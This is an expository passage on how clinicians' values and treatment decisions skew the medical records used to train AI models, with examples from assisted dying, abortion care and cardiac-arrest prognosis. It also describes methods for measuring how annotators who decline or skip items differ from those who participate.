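Community Notes may be the easiest place to test who leaves, because X publishes the full history of ratings. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that the number of active raters has stayed roughly flat for two years. Nudo and colleagues cite earlier research finding that contributors whose notes are rarely published are less likely to remain active, so the programme may be losing people whose views seldom win agreement. Researchers could compare how people who later stopped and people who continued rated the same notes in their first month.

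## Clinical records: decisions made only by willing clinicians

Many medical AI models learn from records that clinicians made while treating patients. A developer can use each decision in these records as a label or a demonstration. Clinicians' values can skew the records in two ways. First, clinicians who object to a procedure make no decisions about it, so the records contain only the judgments of willing colleagues. Second, some decisions hide the outcome of the alternative. If doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered on continued support.

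### How clinicians come to assess assisted dying

Since 2021 New Zealand has allowed assisted dying for competent adults who have a terminal illness, are likely to die within six months, are in irreversible decline and are suffering unbearably. Two doctors assess each request independently. If either doubts the patient's capacity to decide, a psychiatrist assesses it. For *Early experiences of the End of Life Choice Act 2019*, Dehkhoda, Frey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners who did this work in the law's first year. Together they had taken part in about 230 assessments, between 3 and 30 each.

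Several had personal reasons for taking up the work, such as a long-held belief in bodily autonomy or the experience of watching a relative or patient die slowly and in pain. One had been "very against the concept" until they worked in a hospital and saw how badly some people die. Another had meant to help only their own patients, then realised that they were probably the only doctor in the region offering the service. The group therefore includes people who changed their minds and people who stepped in to fill a gap, but nobody who still rejects the practice.

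The 22 generally thought the legal criteria were too strict. All found the six-month limit the hardest criterion to apply, because life expectancy is difficult to predict. The limit also excludes people with slower diseases, such as some patients with motor neurone disease. Many questioned why patients must consent again on the day of the death. All considered colleagues' conscientious objection a barrier for patients.

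The law's criteria leave room for judgment. Some practitioners let the patient decide what counts as unbearable suffering, while others found the criterion confusing because they had no clinical way to measure it. These practitioners valued safeguards, and a doctor can faithfully apply a law they think is too strict. But an assessor who considers the six-month limit unfair may also give a patient the benefit of the doubt when the prognosis could be five months or eight. We can't tell from the interviews whether this happens, because no objectors assessed the same patients. The nearest evidence is the survey of psychiatrists that John Peteet presented, in which judgments of capacity varied sharply with the psychiatrists' views on assisted dying.

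### Why other clinicians decline

For *Factors Influencing Practitioner Choice in Nonparticipation in Medical Assistance in Dying*, Brown, Goodridge and Thorpe (2020) interviewed 35 Canadian practitioners who did not take part in assisted dying. Their personal reasons were their faith, their philosophy of care, their idea of a clinician's duty and their comfort with death. Those who thought they might be able to take part also weighed risk, time, their community's reaction and how visible their involvement would be.

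Many clinicians who decline to provide assisted dying do not object to it. In *Factors That Influence Access to Medical Assistance in Dying Services*, a review of 58 studies, Hewitt, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found that doctors may agree with assisted dying in principle but be unwilling to provide it. Workload, poor pay and fear for their reputation discourage them. Some willing clinicians can't take part because their faith-based institution restricts it. As with annotators, these absences probably skew the records less than refusals on principle do.

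Attitude surveys show the same gap between approval and participation. In *Exploring perspectives of Scottish medical students*, 72.4% of respondents fully supported legalisation, but only 61.7% were definitely willing to take part. In *Healthcare professionals’ attitudes towards euthanasia in the Balearic Islands*, 92.6% of respondents supported providing euthanasia in the public health system, and 12.6% called themselves conscientious objectors. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one respondent in twenty supported the service but objected to providing it. A developer therefore can't infer that everyone missing from the records opposes the law. These surveys also don't measure how clinicians rank values such as autonomy and the preservation of life.

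The missing clinicians may also have expertise that the others lack. *Attitudes Toward Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide Among Norwegian Palliative Care Physicians* reports that 10.3% of palliative care physicians said they might help with assisted suicide if Norway legalised it, compared with 20.5% of a general sample of physicians. The records may therefore lack specialist judgment on whether a patient's suffering is treatable.

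A doctor's participation can also vary from patient to patient. Hewitt and colleagues report that doctors' willingness depends partly on whether the patient has, for example, dementia or heart failure, or is mainly "tired of living". If many doctors who accept straightforward cases turn down these patients, the records of the most disputed requests come from an even smaller and more accepting group of doctors.

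### Why a second assessor does not remove the skew

Canada also requires two independent assessments. *Descriptions and Experiences with Medical Assistance in Dying Models Across Canada* (Stafinski, Rumsey and colleagues, 2026) draws on 113 interviews from every province and territory except Nunavut. Where one office receives all requests, it usually assigns both assessors. Elsewhere, the doctor or nurse practitioner who receives a request typically arranges the assessments. Some programmes forbid contact between assessors, while others let the second talk to the first before deciding.

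Blinding the second assessor prevents the first from influencing the second's judgment, but it doesn't add anyone from outside the group of willing clinicians. Most Canadian jurisdictions have a process for resolving disagreements between assessors, typically a third assessment if discussion fails. In the New Zealand cases that Dehkhoda and colleagues describe, conflicting assessments made the patient ineligible.

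Suppose 60% of qualified clinicians are willing to assess requests, and each has an 80% chance of finding a certain borderline patient eligible. The other 40% would each have a 30% chance of doing so, even if they set aside their view of assisted dying and considered only the legal criteria. The average chance across all qualified clinicians is 60%. The table shows how often the patient would qualify if assessors judged independently.

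| Rule | Willing assessors only | Assessors drawn from all qualified clinicians | Skew (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessment | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Two assessments, both must be favourable | 64% | 36% | 28 |
| Two assessments, with a third to break a tie | 90% | 65% | 25 |

A second assessment makes approval less likely, so it can protect patients from one careless or overconfident assessor. But it increases the skew in this example, because the difference between the groups affects both decisions. Adding a third assessor from the same group doesn't correct the skew.

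The Canadian criteria leave plenty of room for such differences. One route to eligibility requires that a natural death be "reasonably foreseeable", which federal law does not define. Stafinski and colleagues found interpretations ranging from "days to weeks" to "5–10 years", often depending on the assessor's experience. Hewitt and colleagues report that Dutch doctors also vary in how they interpret their country's criteria, so even willing assessors don't apply the criteria uniformly.

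Some patients are missing from the records too. The New Zealand practitioners had heard from patients whose doctors refused to refer them or withheld information about assisted dying. A patient who gives up at that point leaves no assessment for a model to learn from. The patients who reached these practitioners were mostly of European descent and well educated, and few were Māori. A model trained on assessments of these patients might work poorly for others, even if every assessor judged fairly.

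### How many decisions, and who makes them

National totals show how large this body of records could become. Ireland (2026) reports in *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada* that Health Canada's most recent data, as of June 2026, ran to the end of 2024. Desautels (2026), in *How Quebec has influenced medical assistance in dying across Canada*, gives Canada's latest annual total as 16,499 assisted deaths, or 5.1% of all deaths. At two assessments each, that is about 33,000 assessments, not counting requests that assessors turned down or patients did not pursue.

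Those totals count deaths, so they don't show how many practitioners made the decisions. A developer would need to know how many practitioners there were and how many assessments each carried out. The most active practitioner in the New Zealand study had taken part in ten times as many assessments as the least active. If Canadian practice is similarly uneven, a few busy assessors could supply much of the data.

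It is unclear whether any deployed model is trained on assisted-dying records. Stafinski and colleagues describe standardised assessment forms and mandatory reports to Health Canada, which could serve as training data, but they don't mention any AI system. Some programmes keep assessors' findings out of the patient's electronic record to protect the independence of the second assessment, so a model trained on ordinary hospital records would miss them. Skew in assisted-dying models is therefore foreseeable, but no one has measured it.

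### Abortion care

Abortion records may be more skewed, because in some countries most of the relevant specialists refuse to perform abortions. Darzé and Barroso Júnior (2018), in *Prevalence, Attitudes, and Factors Motivating Conscientious Objection toward Reproductive Health*, cite older figures showing that 70% of gynaecologists and obstetricians in Italy and about 80% of gynaecologists in Portugal refuse. If 70% of specialists are missing from the records, a 5-point difference between them and their colleagues skews the average by 3.5 points, more than the 2 to 3 points estimated from Jurow's mock trials.

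The share of objectors depends heavily on whom researchers ask. *Knowledge, practices, and emotional experiences of Italian midwives and healthcare professionals* reports that 20% of the 552 Italian health professionals surveyed in 2022–2023 identified as objectors. About 85% of the respondents were midwives and the survey concerned abortion for fetal anomalies, so the lower figure doesn't mean that objection has fallen since the earlier count.

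Darzé and Barroso Júnior surveyed 120 medical students in Bahia, Brazil. Of these, 35.8% said they would refuse to provide a lawful abortion to a woman whose pregnancy resulted from rape, but only 5.8% would refuse to prescribe emergency contraception. Among highly religious students, 71% objected to the abortion, compared with 23% of the least religious. Whether students belonged to a religion made no significant difference, so a developer who knew only clinicians' religious affiliation would have little basis for correcting the skew.

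Their paper also gives a reason to be careful about adding the missing judgments. Brazilian doctors often refuse because they don't believe the woman was raped, and they demand proof. Darzé and Barroso Júnior write that this disregards the law. Records from willing doctors alone would probably underrepresent this suspicion. A model meant to apply Brazilian law should not learn it, so the skewed records might be more accurate here than balanced ones.

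### When a decision hides the outcome

An assisted death also removes evidence that could have shown an assessor's prognosis was wrong, because nobody can check whether the patient would otherwise have died within six months. A model trained on these cases could learn to reproduce assessors' prognoses, but not to tell which were right.

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier human decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it approves the loan. The problem is especially serious after cardiac arrest. Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, and some take days to wake up. If doctors see no chance of recovery, most American families choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

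Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 such patients from one American hospital. They knew the outcome for 1,026, who either recovered or did not recover despite continued treatment. They could not know whether the other 1,650 (61.7%) would have recovered with continued treatment.

A panel of 38 international experts had already reviewed most of these cases. In video sessions, small groups studied a patient's records, including brain scans, and could ask questions. Each expert then privately estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive. They chose one of seven categories, ranging from "no chance" to "more likely than not". Schoeffer and colleagues used the 1,428 cases that had estimates from three experts.

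They then trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the unknown outcomes. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for discussing withdrawal, so the table shows how many patients with unknown outcomes fell at or below it.

| How the model handled unknown outcomes | Predicted chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|
| Left these patients out | 30.1% |
| Left them out, but gave more weight to known patients who resembled them | 31.0% |
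| Assumed that none would have recovered | 52.0% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar known patient | 23.4% |
| Used each expert's estimate separately | 6.7% |
| Used the experts' average | 6.9% |
| Used the most optimistic expert | 0.6% |
| Used experts only where all three fell on the same side of 1% | 10.9% |
| Used experts only where all three said 1% or less | 43.9% |
| Did the same, with more weight for known patients who resembled the unknown ones | 42.7% |

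About 860 of the 1,650 patients would be at or below the threshold if every withdrawal was correct, compared with about 10 if the most optimistic expert was right.

Schoeffer and colleagues measured each model's AUC on patients with known outcomes. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who recovered above one who did not (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All ten models scored between 0.921 and 0.927, so this usual test gave no reason to prefer one over another. But for 323 of the patients with unknown outcomes (19.6%), at least one model predicted essentially no chance of recovery (1% or less) while another predicted more than 10%.

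The models ranked patients differently, so they did not differ only in overall optimism. Seventy-four patients were in the bottom third according to one model and the top third according to another. For one patient, the model that used the most optimistic expert predicted a chance of over 70%, while the one that copied the most similar patient predicted less than 5%. For another patient, the two models' predictions were reversed.

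Part of the spread arises because the researchers converted each expert's category to its upper limit, so "5% to 10%" became 10%. Using midpoints would have lowered the predictions of the models that relied on experts. But this can't explain the differences among the four models that did not use experts, whose shares at or below the threshold ranged from 23% to 52%.

### How a prediction can fulfil itself

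Medical researchers often assume that every withdrawal of life support was correct, which can make a mistaken belief look well supported. Suppose 100 patients in a coma show the same sign, and 10 of them would recover with continued treatment. Doctors who consider the sign hopeless withdraw life support from 90 patients, including 9 of those 10, so only one patient recovers. If a developer treats every death as proof that recovery was impossible, the model will estimate a 1% chance of recovery for patients with this sign, when the true chance with continued treatment is 10%.

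Doctors who follow the model and apply the 1% threshold then withdraw life support from the next 100 patients with the sign. None recovers, so even 1% looks too optimistic in the new records, and a test on those records would rate the model as highly accurate. Leaving out the patients who died after withdrawal would have given the correct 10% in this example, but only because the doctors' choices were unrelated to who could recover. In practice, doctors are more likely to continue treatment when they see signs of hope.

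*Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that doctors limited treatment early for about a third of coma patients with an indeterminate prognosis.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), the study that assembled the 38 experts, provides the best evidence on how many such patients might have recovered. It covered 1,431 patients who died with their potential for recovery unknown. At least one expert thought the patient had a 1% or greater chance of recovery in 913 cases (63.8%), but all the experts who reviewed the case thought so in only 227 (15.9%).

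The 63.8% includes every patient for whom at least one of several experts was hopeful, but the typical estimate was below 1%. The experts unanimously put the chance at 10% or more for only 18 patients. They knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Experts who worked at the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders did. Local habits may therefore influence even a careful review, and a hospital that asks its own staff to fill gaps in its records could reproduce the original pessimism.

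Withdrawing treatment from someone with a small chance of recovery can also be reasonable, for example when the family decides that the patient would not have wanted weeks of intensive care for a 2% chance. But it is a mistake to record the death as evidence that the chance was zero.

Schoeffer and colleagues attribute all 1,650 unknown outcomes to withdrawal, but the expert-review study used a broader definition. Of its 1,431 patients, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included them because unrecorded decisions, such as not offering dialysis, may have contributed to their deaths.

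### The 2026 follow-up

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used the same expert estimates to ask how developers should test such models. Their data covered 2,497 patients, 1,429 of whom had unknown outcomes. They scored each model against actual outcomes for the patients whose outcomes were known, and separately against the experts' average estimate for the rest.

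They also built a neural network with two adjustable settings, one controlling how closely the model followed the experts on unknown cases and the other giving extra weight to known patients who had not recovered. The table compares three versions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25.

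| Version | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderately aligned with experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strongly aligned with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

A developer who looked only at the AUC would consider the three versions equivalent. The version trained on known outcomes gave the other patients a much higher chance of recovery than the experts did, as expected given that 68% of the patients with known outcomes had recovered. Strong alignment brought the model's predictions close to the experts', but partly by giving nearly everyone a low chance of recovery, including patients who did recover. The strongly aligned version had a worse Brier score than a model that always predicted 50%.

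Shen and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose openly between accuracy on known cases and agreement with experts on unknown ones. The moderate version is a plausible compromise, but the data cannot establish that it is the right one. A model that agrees with the experts may still be inaccurate, because the experts may be wrong. Both studies also rely on patients from a single hospital, and other hospitals may withdraw treatment earlier or later.

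### When the known cases are misleading

The cardiac-arrest models performed well on patients with known outcomes, but nobody could disprove their predictions for the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found a way to check models on patients whom doctors had not selected for testing. They trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, whether a patient would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The training data came from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test of their coronary arteries.

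The models' AUC was between 0.740 and 0.770 among tested patients. For untested patients, the researchers checked the predictions against deaths and other major cardiac events over the next 30 days. The AUC fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

Schubert and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' reasons for testing. A doctor may send someone with a normal-looking ECG for the test because of severe chest pain or a worrying blood result. Patients who receive the test despite a normal ECG are therefore unusually likely to be ill. A model given only the ECG can learn that a normal trace is a warning sign and will then misjudge the many healthy, untested patients with normal traces. The observant annotators in the missing-not-at-random example were misleading for a similar reason.

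The choice of condition made a large difference. The researchers trained further models on patients from a Chinese hospital and applied them to the untested American patients. A model for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which often show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which may leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310. Of the tenth of patients this model rated safest, 34.3% had a major cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk.

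The 30-day events are an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis, because some people with heart disease have no event within a month and others have one for a different reason. But the pattern was similar for deaths alone, and the researchers reproduced the reversal in a simulation in which they knew the truth. In that simulation, giving more weight to tested patients whose ECGs resembled those of untested patients did not solve the problem. Weighting worked only when it also used the information that had led doctors to order the test, and the model did not have that information.

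### A cousin of conscientious objection

In the cardiac studies, doctors decided to stop treatment, usually together with the family, because they expected a poor outcome. The record contains their judgment but not what would have happened to the patient if treatment had continued. This differs from conscientious objection. When a clinician refuses to assess a request for assisted dying, the record lacks a judgment that the clinician could have given.

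A developer could ask objectors for some of the missing judgments, since a clinician who would never take part in a patient's death might still agree to review an anonymous file and say whether the patient had the capacity to decide. But once life support has been withdrawn, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had continued, and even 38 leading specialists could only estimate it.

The two problems are still related, because in both cases a clinician's beliefs help determine what the record contains, and the missing information probably differs from the rest. Objectors to assisted dying leave gaps in the data, but doctors who refuse on moral grounds to withdraw life support could fill some of the gaps left when other doctors withdraw it. They keep treating patients whom those doctors would have allowed to die, so the record shows whether the patients recover. Elmer and colleagues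 note that some researchers have studied cardiac arrest in places where law or culture rules out withdrawal, although doctors there may still treat apparently hopeless patients less intensively.

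## Measuring how decliners differ from participants

A developer can try to measure the opinions of people who refuse to rate answers about assisted dying, but can't recover the outcome of treatment that doctors withdrew. Of the three numbers in the skew formula, the developer already has the participants' average and can get the share who decline from a log of refusals, but the decliners' average is harder to get. In rough order of cost, the developer can infer it from an outside survey, vary the pay offered to raters and look for signs that decliners differ from participants, or ask some of the decliners. A model's accuracy score can't replace these methods, because participants usually supply the test labels too.

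### Logging refusals

For each invitation, the developer should record the topic, the pay, the task description, the number of reminders, whether the person opened the invitation and what they decided. Anyone who declines can then answer one optional question about why. The choices might include low pay, lack of time, privacy, distrust of the company, distress, objection to AI, and moral or religious objection to the topic. Asking only after a refusal keeps the question from influencing people who go on to label. Moral and religious beliefs are sensitive information, so the developer should store the reasons separately from names and payment details.

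In the assisted-dying example, an ideal log would show 200 refusals on principle out of 1,000 invitations. Real logs are less reliable because people find it easier to tell a company "no time" than "I think this is killing". Suppose 60 of the 200 objectors choose "no time", and the developer assumes that they would have approved of the answer at the participants' rate of 60%. The developer would then estimate a skew of 0.14 × (60 − 20) = 5.6 points instead of 8, even with the correct 20% approval rate for the other 140 objectors.

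The log also leaves out people who never applied, and it contains no judgments of the chatbot's answers. A high rate of moral refusal on one topic is a reason to investigate that topic, but the size of the skew remains unknown.

### Comparing participants with a population survey

A developer can ask participants a question from a good national survey and compare their answers with the survey's results. The question should be about the contested practice itself, because in *Chain of Alignment* matching demographics did not prevent a gap in opinion. The developer should use the survey's exact wording and ask the question before any labelling. Eckman and colleagues note that earlier questions can change how people interpret later ones, and that opinion questions are especially vulnerable to this.

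If the survey covers the target population, the developer can use it to infer the decliners' views. Suppose 85% of the 800 participants say the law should allow assisted dying, compared with 72% in the survey. The participants contribute 0.8 × 85 = 68 of the 72 points, which leaves 4 points for the fifth who declined. Support among decliners must therefore be 4 / 0.2 = 20%.

*Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation for the 2020 US presidential election. Researchers had posted a questionnaire to 8,000 addresses from the sample of a large election study, and 48.3% of the eligible people replied. More than 85% of those who replied said they had voted, but official turnout was 66.4%. If their answers were true, only 42.4% of the people who never replied voted. Some respondents may have falsely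 claimed to have voted, in which case turnout among those who never replied would be higher.

This method magnifies errors when few people decline. If the survey's 72% is wrong by 3 points, the estimate of the decliners' support is wrong by 3 / 0.2 = 15 points. Opinion surveys also lack an equivalent of the official vote count, and some people decline to answer them too. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs et al., 2026) reports that the 2024 edition of the same election study had response rates of 33.4% in person and 37.7% online. Someone who objects only to building a chatbot may still answer a pollster, but someone who distrusts all large institutions may refuse to do either. The comparison would then understate the gap between decliners and participants.

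The calculation shows that decliners are more opposed to assisted dying than participants are, but not how they would rate a response that explains how to apply for it. The ratings from participants who oppose assisted dying are only a rough guide, because these participants may be less strongly opposed than the people who declined.

### Varying pay at random

If decliners would judge as participants do, recruiting more of them should not change the average judgment. A developer can test this by randomly assigning people to groups and offering each group different pay to take part. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so a difference in their answers suggests that different kinds of people took part.

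*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) used this test in a survey about work during Norway's first COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway drew a random sample of 10,000 adults and invited 92% of them to answer online. Each person was randomly assigned a chance, from zero to 10%, of winning a card worth about $110 for completing the survey. Participation was 45.7% among people with no chance of a prize and 51.6% among those with a 7% or 10% chance. The share of participants who had applied for unemployment benefits also rose, from 7.5% to 10.4%.

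These figures indicate how the extra participants differed from the rest. Out of every 100 people invited without a prize, 45.7 took part and about 3.4 of them had applied for benefits. With the better chance of a prize, 51.6 took part and about 5.4 had applied. The prize brought in 5.9 more people, of whom about 2, or a third, had applied for benefits. This assumes that anyone who would answer without a prize would also answer with one. The table gives the estimates Dutz and colleagues made from unrounded data.

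| | Would take part without a prize | Would take part only for the better chance |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for unemployment benefits | 7.5% | 31.9% |
| Lost their job or were furloughed | 3.4% | 32.3% |
| Worked fewer hours | 21.0% | 76.7% |
| Average monthly earnings before the lockdown | $3,666 | $6,806 |

The estimates in the last column are imprecise. For benefits, the true figure could be between about 9% and 54%. But the two groups did not differ significantly in age, sex, immigration status or schooling, so comparing their demographics would not have revealed the skew.

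Statistics Norway could also look up the earnings and employment of everyone it had invited, including those who did not answer. These records showed that higher pay for taking part had made the skew worse. Before the lockdown, participants with no chance of a prize earned 18% more than the population average, while those with the better chance earned 30% more. In the latter group, 58% had a job after the lockdown. The true employment rate was 57% before the lockdown and then fell by 7 percentage points, so an analyst relying on this group would have concluded that hardly any jobs had been lost.

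Dutz and colleagues distinguish people who saw the invitation and turned it down from people who never saw it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions. Prizes brought in people who wanted more in return for taking part, while reminders shifted the mix of participants the other way. A refusal log should therefore record whether each person opened the invitation.

The test reveals only people who respond to money, which is its main weakness when applied to objectors. If none of the 200 objectors would rate answers about assisted dying for any amount of money, doubling the pay would leave approval at 60%, and the developer could wrongly conclude that there was no skew. Some objectors may even find the work more offensive when the pay is higher. *Survey Statistics* (2025) quotes the political scientist Shiro Kuriwaki as saying of randomised methods like this one that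 "no leverage comes for free". Finding no change in the answers is only weak evidence that there is no skew, though a change is good evidence of one.

The test also needs many participants. Suppose double pay raises participation from 80% to 84%, and the newcomers approve of the answer 20% of the time. Average approval would fall from 60% to 58.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual standard of significance, the developer would need more than 10,000 participants in each pay group. Fewer would be enough if each person rated many similar answers, because averaging reduces noise. Dutz and colleagues re-analysed an earlier study that had found little evidence of skew, and concluded that it had been too small to detect meaningful differences in all but one of the outcomes they considered.

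Skews in different groups can also cancel out, leaving the overall average unchanged. *Nonignorable Nonresponse in Political Surveys* (Bailey, 2024) analyses a 2019 survey that used randomised recruitment and suggests that nonresponse lowered measured support for Donald Trump among Democrats and raised it among Republicans. A developer should therefore compare the pay groups within each religious or political group as well as overall.

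Finally, pay may change how people answer as well as who takes part. This was not a serious concern in Norway, where 98% of answers about benefit applications matched official records, and that rate hardly varied by prize. Opinions can't be checked against official records, but a developer could give a random half of the existing annotators a pay rise and see whether their labels change.

### Asking decliners to judge a few items

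The most direct test is to choose some decliners at random and ask them to judge a few items once. The choice should be random because decliners who volunteered for a follow-up would probably be those with the mildest objections. The developer should make clear that this is not another attempt to recruit them. Someone who won't help build a chatbot might still agree if the developer promises to use the answers only to measure the skew.

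Suppose the developer follows up 50 of the 200 decliners and 40 answer. Ten of the 40, or 25%, approve of the chatbot's answer. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 38%. The estimated skew is 0.2 × (60 − 25) = 7 points, with a range of about 4 to 10. The true values in the example, 20% approval and a skew of 8 points, are within these ranges.

Forty answers are enough to show that the decliners differ from the participants, but not always enough to determine a label. Participants approved of the second answer in the batch 55% of the time. If the follow-up again found 25% approval among decliners, the estimate for all 1,000 people would be 49%, with a range of about 46% to 52%, so the developer still wouldn't know whether a majority approved.

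The more people decline, the more precisely a developer needs to know their average. If 20% decline, estimating the skew to within 1 point requires knowing the decliners' average to within 5 points, which takes about 290 answers from decliners in a large project. If only 5% decline, a 13-point error in their average changes the estimated skew by less than 1 point, so 40 answers are plenty.

The ten people who did not answer are a bigger concern. If all ten would have disapproved, the approval rate among the 50 would be 20% and the estimated skew 8 points; if all ten would have approved, they would be 40% and 4 points. The first case is more plausible when the strongest objectors are also the hardest to persuade to answer.

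Researchers sometimes assume that the most reluctant respondents are representative of people who never answer. This assumption fails badly in the American turnout data. Among people who replied to the first mailing, 87.9% said they had voted, compared with 81.9% of those who replied only after a further mailing. The late responders' rate was lower, but still far above the 42.4% implied for people who never replied. Assuming that those people voted at the same rate as the late responders would have put turnout at about 84%, still far above the official 66.4%.

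Annotators have also had instructions and practice that decliners in a follow-up have not, which could explain part of any difference between the groups. The developer should therefore give the same short form to a random sample of people who accepted the job, before they begin training. The choice of items matters too, because the gap can vary from one answer to another. Giving each decliner a different random handful of the contested items covers more of the data without making anyone's task longer.

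### Skipped items

People who accept the work but skip some items are easier to study, because the developer has their other labels. But it is hard to work out why they skipped those items.

For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired workers through the freelancing website Upwork to sort 3,000 texts into categories, and told them to enter 0 if they were unsure. Ten workers sorted complaints about financial products and left an average of 7.9% unlabelled. Nine workers sorted film plots by genre and left an average of 3.0% unlabelled. The workers were right about 79% of the complaints but only 57% of the plots. People evidently don't always skip more texts on the task they do worse at, perhaps because they don't notice their mistakes.

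Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, analysed the skips in the complaints data. They study active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which items to show annotators so that it learns as much as possible from each request. They argue that a skip can be informative. If people tend to skip texts that lie between two categories, a skip suggests that the text lies between two categories.

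Each of the ten workers answered between 75% and 97% of the complaints. The researchers ranked the complaints by predictive entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several categories and low when it concentrates it on one. Workers answered 97.2% of the tenth of complaints with the lowest entropy and 82.7% of the tenth with the highest. Using the skips as information improved the classifier only slightly. After 600 additional requests, its error rate was 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for a method that allowed for the chance of a skip but did not learn from the skips.

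These results are about difficulty, since the workers had no way to record an objection and few people have moral reasons not to sort complaints about mortgages. One worker still skipped about a quarter of the items, so a high skip rate is not evidence of objection. The statistical model also assumes that among items with the same text features, skipping does not depend on the correct category. That assumption is reasonable for financial complaints but not for moral judgments. When two people read the same answer about assisted dying, the one who would have disapproved of it may be more likely to skip it.

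A developer can separate the effects of difficulty from those of objection by comparing contested and uncontested items that are equally hard. In the hypothetical figures below, the uncontested items are answers about ordinary hospital care.

| Share of items answered | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hospital care | 97% | 83% |
| Assisted dying | 90% | 77% |

Difficulty lowers the response rate by 13 or 14 points on both topics, and the contested topic lowers it by another 6 or 7 points. If most of the assisted-dying items had been hard and most of the others easy, a simple comparison of the two topics could have suggested a topic effect of up to 20 points.

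The developer then has to check who skipped. The figures in the table would arise if 7% of annotators skipped every item about assisted dying and the rest treated both topics alike. They could also arise if every annotator skipped a few more items on that topic. The first pattern suggests objection or distress in a small group, while the second suggests that the items were harder than they seemed. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan's model gives each annotator a baseline response rate and separate effects for difficulty and length. A developer could add an effect for contested topics:

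log-odds that annotator *j* answers item *i* = *a*(*j*) + *b*(*j*) × difficulty(*i*) + *c*(*j*) × contested(*i*)

Here contested(*i*) is 1 for items on the contested topic and 0 for others. A strongly negative *c*(*j*) identifies someone who avoids the topic at every level of difficulty.

Predictive entropy is a poor measure of difficulty for this purpose. When people disagree about whether to approve of an answer, a model trained on their labels will be uncertain about it, even if everyone understands the answer. Adjusting for that uncertainty would remove part of the effect the developer is looking for. A better measure would be how often people correctly answer a factual question about the same text, such as whether it mentions a waiting period.

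It also helps to offer separate buttons for "I'm not sure" and "I would rather not judge this". These options need not encourage laziness. In an experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, fewer than 3% of annotators chose "don't know" when they could, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. The second button should let annotators give a more detailed reason. Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity, and recommend different remedies for each. For example, an ambiguous item needs clearer instructions, but these won't help someone who considers the task wrong.

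Annotators may choose the wrong button, so the time they spend on an item can help check their choice. A skip after two seconds looks more like avoidance of the topic, while a skip after two minutes looks more like difficulty. Eckman and colleagues point out that recording these times raises privacy concerns.

None of this shows how the people who skipped an item would have labeled it. The developer can ask them to judge a few of the contested items once, as in the follow-up of decliners, and they should be easier to reach than decliners. Until then, letting an active-learning algorithm treat these skips as a sign of ordinary difficulty would be risky. An algorithm that avoids items people tend to skip could stop requesting labels on the contested topic, or send those items only to annotators who are willing to answer.

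### Inferring values from clinical choices

The follow-up and the skip tests measure opinions about particular items. Measuring whether objectors also have different priorities in general would be useful, because that could affect labels on many subjects. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) developed VALUEPRISM, a method that infers such priorities from medical decisions. It relies on choices because both doctors and language models often act differently from the values they profess.

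VALUEPRISM consists of 50 short dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, doctors must either keep a very premature baby with severe brain bleeding on a ventilator, as the parents wish, or remove the tube and provide comfort care. A language model drafted the dilemmas. Physicians reviewed 110 of them, rejected 60 and edited many of the rest.

Each option has a tag for each of four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness between patients and the public). The tag is +1 if the option promotes the value, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it violates it. For each value, Δ is the first option's tag minus the second's. If *p* is the probability of choosing the first option, then:

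log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*(A)Δ(A) + *w*(B)Δ(B) + *w*(N)Δ(N) + *w*(J)Δ(J)

The letters stand for the four values, and *w* is the importance the decision-maker gives to a value, not a weight for adjusting survey data. Suppose the first option promotes autonomy and violates nonmaleficence, the second does the reverse, and neither affects the other two values. Then Δ(A) is 2 and Δ(N) is −2. For someone with *w*(A) = 0.5 and *w*(N) = 0.3, the right-hand side is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, which gives about a 60% chance of choosing the first option. In practice, a statistical program starts from the 50 choices and finds the four *w*s that best fit them.

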